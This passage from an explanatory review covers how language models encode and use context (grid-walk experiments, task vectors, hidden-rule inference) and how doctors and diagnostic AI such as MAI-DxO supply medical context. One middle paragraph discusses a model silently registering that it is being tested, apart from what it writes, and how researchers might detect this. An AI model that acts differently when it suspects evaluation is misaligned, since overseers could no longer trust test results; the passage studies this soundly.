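Biedenkapp argues that the field treats context too simply, as one fixed list of numbers, and names three gaps. Agents do not distinguish between conditions that the environment imposes, such as gravity, and conditions that their own behaviour affects, such as battery charge. They also lack ways to handle contexts that change at different speeds. The ground under a robot changes abruptly when it steps from pavement onto grass, while its battery drains gradually. Finally, most research covers physical quantities and neglects abstract conditions such as team roles, resource budgets and laws. A car that crosses from a German motorway with no speed limit into a neighbouring country has to drive differently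 even if the road surface is identical.

Biedenkapp proposes these as research directions but does not test them. The third gap is the most relevant to application context. An agent can estimate a road's friction from a detailed enough camera image, but the speed limit is set by law, so somebody has to supply it or the agent has to learn it elsewhere.

### How a prompt rearranges a model's representations

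Language models receive their task context as text, so researchers can change the context and see how the activations change. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a square grid and took a random walk between neighbouring words. The prompt contained only the words visited, in order, with no mention of the grid.

Park and colleagues gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and averaged its activations for each word. Once the prompt was long enough, the words' positions along the two directions of greatest variation shifted suddenly into the shape of the grid. They measured this by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. This total was lowest shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. Copying word pairs from earlier in the prompt could not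 explain how accuracy rose.

The result was different for words that already had a strong order. The model normally represents the days of the week as a circle. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new, shuffled ring, the calendar circle stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring. The ordinary and temporary meanings occupied different directions, much like the factored subspaces that Shai and colleagues found. Each plane contained a recognisable ring, which is better evidence of separation than the right angle between the planes, because the method always returns perpendicular directions.

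Context reshapes activations differently in different tasks. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied the path activations trace from one word to the next in Gemma-2-27B, another open model. On grid walks, a longer context made the path straighter in the middle layers, and straighter paths were associated with better predictions. When the prompt consisted of example questions and answers, straightness was not consistently related to whether the model solved the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use several mechanisms to learn from context and that the prompt's structure affects which one they use.

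### Compact codes for a task

A prompt with several examples, such as words paired with their opposites, can also produce a compact code for the task. Two groups reported this in 2023, one calling the code a *task vector* and the other a *function vector*. To extract a task vector, researchers record a middle layer's activations at the last token before the answer. They then run the model on a new word with no examples and replace the activations at the matching token with the recorded ones. The model often gives the opposite of the new word, although the new prompt contains nothing about opposites. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the vector restores only part of the examples' effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

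Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined when this code forms. A simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at tokens throughout the prompt. But activations that could *transfer* the task to another prompt appeared only at certain tokens, above all the colon just before an answer. More examples made the code at that colon more effective in 12 of 14 simple tasks. In the two exceptions, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list, even a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to track a running state, which a single vector does not capture.

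### Context that a model encodes but does not use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can apply a structure like Park and colleagues' grid to a new problem. They call a representation *deployable* if it causally affects the model's response, and *inert* if researchers can read it from the activations but the model does not use it.

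Four open models were good at continuing a random walk on a grid of words when the walk appeared in their own unfinished reply. Their accuracy fell sharply when the same walk appeared in a user's message and they had to answer afterwards, even though their activations during the walk reflected the grid at least as well. In a harder test, the prompt added examples of a hidden rule, such as "go from each word to the one two squares below". Accuracy reached only about 40% on the small grid and was mostly lower elsewhere. It rose substantially when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself explains only part of the failure.

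Models that write out their reasoning did better. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, solved some of the problems when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors once they had the coordinates. Later models may do much better, but the distinction between encoding a context and using it applies to any model.

A model may write that it suspects a test, but it may also register the test in an internal variable. Such a variable would be something in the activations that differs between tests and real use, whether or not the model writes about it. Counting written suspicions can miss this variable, and a written suspicion need not affect what the model does next. Finding a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones would not show that the model registers a test, because the prompts may differ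 only in style. Researchers would have to keep the style fixed while varying the evidence of a test, and then alter the activations along that direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Whether context is a separate factor

The most direct evidence comes from *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026). In its task, a model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. The correct answers for all four words sometimes reverse without warning. A model that infers the hidden context can then make one mistake and answer correctly for the other words, while a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on each one.

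Zeng and Wang sorted sessions by whether the model did better than chance straight after its first mistake. Open models did so in only 16.2% of sessions, far less often than people, though larger models did so more often. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two contexts apart using activations for two of the words, and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 85% in sessions where the model inferred the switch and 75% in the others. The classifier could do better than chance on new words only if the model encoded the context in related ways for different words.

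They also measured whether changing the context moves the activations for different words in parallel directions, with a score of 1 meaning perfectly parallel. The score was 0.50 in sessions with inference and 0.41 in those without. The corresponding score for word identity, which measures whether two words differ in the same direction in both contexts, was above 0.95 in both groups. The models therefore kept word identity almost completely separate from context, but the effect of context varied considerably from word to word.

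Two training experiments suggest that the arrangement matters for behaviour. Training on sequences from the task, with different words, raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and made the context directions more parallel. Training the activations directly to be more parallel, without any sequence prediction, raised the share to 43.2%. This is fairly good evidence that a shared context direction helps, but it is not conclusive. Computing the training signal required grouping the activations by context, which may have taught the model to distinguish the contexts in other ways too.

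Language models therefore hold context partly as a separate factor and partly mixed into everything else. Different words partly share a direction that represents a hidden switch between two sets of rules, and researchers can move the code for a simple task from one prompt to another. But in the grid experiments, the context is the arrangement of the words relative to one another, and no one has isolated a separate variable that could be removed without changing the words. A model may also fail to use context that a classifier can read. In sessions where the model failed to infer the switch, a classifier could still identify the current set of rules about 90% of the time just before each new word appeared.

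## Experts as a source of context in medicine

A language model can infer a hidden rule from its prompt when the prompt contains evidence of the rule, but a medical image often doesn't show why someone took it or how a doctor plans to use the result. Andreas Holzinger's group therefore argues that medical AI needs a *doctor in the loop*, an expert who takes part in the system's learning or decisions and supplies the missing context.

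### The case for a doctor in the loop

Suppose fat droplets fill about 30% of the tissue in two liver samples, one from a patient with abnormal blood tests and the other from a healthy person who has offered to donate part of their liver. In the patient, the fat is a clue to the illness, but in the donor, it raises the question of whether a transplant would be safe. A network could measure the fat perfectly on both slides, but it could not determine from them whether the fat matters for diagnosis or for transplant safety. More slides would not help, because both situations can produce the same slide.

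*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) expresses this kind of dependence as s = f(r, k, c), where s is a statement such as a diagnosis, r is a representation of the case, k is prior knowledge and c is context. Two readers with the same r can therefore make different statements. The paper defines context narrowly, as the technical environment in which a program runs or the physical surroundings in which a person decides, so the reason for a biopsy fits better under knowledge.

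In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues gave further reasons for involving a doctor. Medical data are often scarce, noisy and incomplete, and a diagnosis does not always have a clear right answer to use as a training label. People can grasp a situation at once and generalise well from very few examples. Holzinger and colleagues call a doctor in the loop indispensable "to date", which leaves open that better systems might change this.

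The argument is convincing for information that is missing from the system's input, but a doctor is not the only possible source of it. A referral letter could explain why the patient had a biopsy, and a language model can read the letter. To show that a doctor is indispensable, researchers would have to compare systems with and without one. The 2019 paper offers only reasoning and a worked example.

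### What a pathologist sees in a liver biopsy

In that example, a pathologist diagnosed steatohepatitis (a fatty, inflamed liver) with mild scarring. The tissue looked typical of alcohol damage, but the pathologist ended the diagnosis by asking, "History of alcohol abuse?" Other causes can produce similar tissue, so the pathologist needed information that was not on the slide.

When asked to explain the diagnosis, the pathologist listed about a dozen findings. Some described damage, such as swollen liver cells containing clumps of protein, white blood cells gathered around them, and slight scarring near the central veins. Others described normal features, such as the tissue's intact overall structure. The first finding concerned the quality of the evidence. The sample contained ten usable portal fields, the areas that hold the liver's small vessels and bile ducts, and the pathologist considered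 10 to 15 per slide ideal.

Holzinger and colleagues write that these findings have different weights and causal connections in the pathologist's mental model, which comes from training and experience. They don't specify the weights or connections, so we learn more about what the pathologist looked at than how the pathologist combined the findings.

They also did not run a network on this slide, so the example cannot show what a network would have used. They describe general methods for probing networks, such as *attribution* methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output and often display the result as a heat map. A heat map of this slide might highlight the swollen cells, in agreement with the pathologist. It could not easily show that the tissue's structure is normal or that the sample is large enough, because neither fact belongs to a particular patch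 of the image. It also could not point to the missing history of alcohol use.

Networks may also rely on things that no pathologist would cite. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, mention a skin-cancer network whose predictions were associated with surgeons' markings on the skin. They warn that a network's predictions may depend on the scanner or the slide's source. A heat map could reveal a skin marking, but a scanner, like the lamp in laboratory B, affects the whole image. Plass and colleagues add that different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same image.

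The pathologist's account also has a weakness, because the pathologist gave it after making the diagnosis and the findings an expert lists may not be the ones that led to the decision. A fair comparison would change one finding at a time and check whether the pathologist's and the network's diagnoses change.

### Letting experts name and correct the factors

Designers can bring the two accounts closer by building a system around the expert's terms. A *concept-based* model first estimates quantities that experts have defined, then computes its answer from them. For example, pathologists judge how fast a cancer is growing by staining tissue for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, and measuring the percentage of tumour nuclei that take up the stain. Plass and colleagues recommend that software for this measurement mark the nuclei it has counted and let the pathologist click on any mistakes.

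Suppose the software classifies 1,000 nuclei as tumour nuclei, of which 150 are stained, and reports 15%. The pathologist notices that 100 of the stained nuclei belong to immune cells. Excluding them leaves 50 stained nuclei out of 900, or 5.6%. If the software had reported only the 15%, the pathologist could have rejected that figure but would not have had the counts needed to correct it.

In this design, experts define the factor and can label examples of it, so the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data does not apply. But giving a number a name does not guarantee that it measures only one thing. If a laboratory's stain is unusually dark, the software may count too many nuclei as stained. A number meant to measure cell division would then also depend on the stain, and the pathologist could correct it only after noticing the error.

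Learned features sometimes match expert concepts without this kind of design. Holzinger describes how researchers at a cancer centre in Toronto used a network to turn 840,000 small images of tissue into lists of 512 numbers. Some of these numbers correlated with structures that people recognise. However, a coordinate can correlate strongly with one factor and still respond to others, as the 0.7/0.3 mixture of drug and lamp did.

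Restricting a model to expert concepts can also lose information. Holzinger notes that experts' decision paths use only some of the available features, and Plass and colleagues report that AI can predict certain genetic changes from the appearance of tissue, which humans cannot do. A hospital might therefore prefer a model that reports the expert's concepts but can also use other features. The expert could then correct only part of the model's reasoning.

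Holzinger also wants experts to be able to ask questions such as "what if the cells are slightly bigger?" If the representation mixes cell size with staining, the system may change both when it answers, and the expert will draw the wrong conclusion.

An expert may overrule a network's correct diagnosis, so researchers have to measure whether expert corrections improve diagnoses. Studies often omit even simpler checks. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022), a survey of AI for patient records and health monitoring, found several studies that generated explanations without assessing them.

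### Causability and the scale that measures it

*Causability*, which Holzinger and colleagues want explanations to achieve, is easy to confuse with two related terms:

- *Explainability* concerns the system. An explainable system reveals which parts of its input or internal workings contributed to a result.
- *Causality* is the relation between a cause and its effect, whether or not anyone understands it.
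- *Causability* concerns the person. It is the extent to which an explanation gives someone a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a particular use.

In the cell example, explainability concerns the network's use of the nucleus, which the heat map shows, while causality concerns the drug's effect on the nucleus. If a toxicologist can use the heat map to predict what half the dose would do, it has high causability for that toxicologist and that purpose. The same heat map might not be useful to a microscope technician.

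Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale in 2020 to measure causability. A user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1. As an illustration, a doctor at the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure.

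| Statement (shortened) | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| The data included the known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
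| I found no inconsistencies | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly | 3 |
| I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The doctor gave full marks for understanding causality, although the tool is a prediction model and some of its inputs don't reliably indicate what a treatment would do. For example, people who take medicine for high blood pressure may have a higher risk of heart disease than people who don't, but stopping the medicine would not lower their risk. The scale measures how well users feel they understand, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could get a high score.

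A single rating illustrates the scoring but does not validate the scale. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. Only about half chose the statement about how quickly most people would learn, so the Italian version omits it. Of the nine remaining statements, the one about understanding causality had the lowest score, although it is closest to the purpose of the scale. The researchers did not test whether people give the same ratings at different times.

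*Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations* (Rinderknecht, von Winning and colleagues, 2024) tested how well doctors' ratings agree. The researchers wrote 40 realistic but fictitious cases of urological cancer and collected treatment recommendations from GPT-4 and from hospital tumour boards, where specialists meet to plan treatment. Two cancer doctors rated each recommendation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.90 for the boards' recommendations and 0.74 for GPT-4's. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers counted ratings one point apart as agreeing.

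Rinderknecht and colleagues then reworded nine of the ten statements to suit treatment recommendations, and agreement rose to 0.95 and 0.81. Familiarity may explain part of the rise, since the same doctors had rated the same recommendations two weeks earlier. The new version replaced the statement about causality with one about whether the recommendation was explained and transparent. It may be better for judging treatment advice, but it no longer measures causal understanding. On this version, the boards averaged 0.99 and GPT-4 averaged 0.90.

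*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises the original scale for putting brevity ahead of validity. Researchers could test causability more directly by showing doctors an explanation and asking them to predict what happens when one finding changes. They could then check whether the doctors who rated the explanation highly also made better predictions.

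### What recent diagnostic results change

Microsoft used its diagnostic system MAI-DxO to test whether a machine does badly when it has to decide what to ask, as it should if doctors are indispensable because machines cannot tell what matters in a case. It published the results in *Science* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, who decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revise their hypotheses as results arrive.

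*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark that turns 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the case. A separate language model holds the rest of the information and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians reached 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that in an earlier study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave a correct or very close diagnosis in 67% of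 early emergency-room cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a doctor to recognise which information is missing. The liver pathologist did this when asking about alcohol, and MAI-DxO has to request such facts in every case. The physicians in the Microsoft study worked alone, however, and specialist teams might have done better on the hardest cases.

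Before the test began, doctors had also examined the patients, described the findings in words and settled the diagnoses that served as the right answers. A system given the phrase "swollen liver cells" in a report does not have to recognise them on a slide. The benchmark also sets the purpose, which is to name the disease rather than to determine whether a fatty liver is fit for transplant or which side effects a patient would accept.

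The cost of tests shows how a diagnostic system's purpose comes from outside the case files. EconoTimes reports that a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. A hospital has to decide how much extra accuracy is worth paying for, though it could write down its priorities once instead of having a doctor state them for every patient.

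Holzinger's more cautious 2021 position, that an expert is *sometimes* needed to add context, therefore fits the evidence better than the claim that an expert is indispensable. Holzinger also gives social, ethical and legal reasons for keeping people in control, and diagnostic accuracy does not settle these concerns.

Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To find out whether doctors add useful context, the researchers would also need a group of doctors who can see and change the system's diagnosis. If those doctors did better than the system alone, their corrections would show what it had missed.

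None of these scores shows that a system has separated the factors behind a disease. A system could mix alcohol use with scarring in its representation and still diagnose every case correctly, just as two networks organised very differently can draw the same skull. To test for this mixing, researchers would have to alter the activations that represent alcohol use and see whether the estimate of scarring changes.
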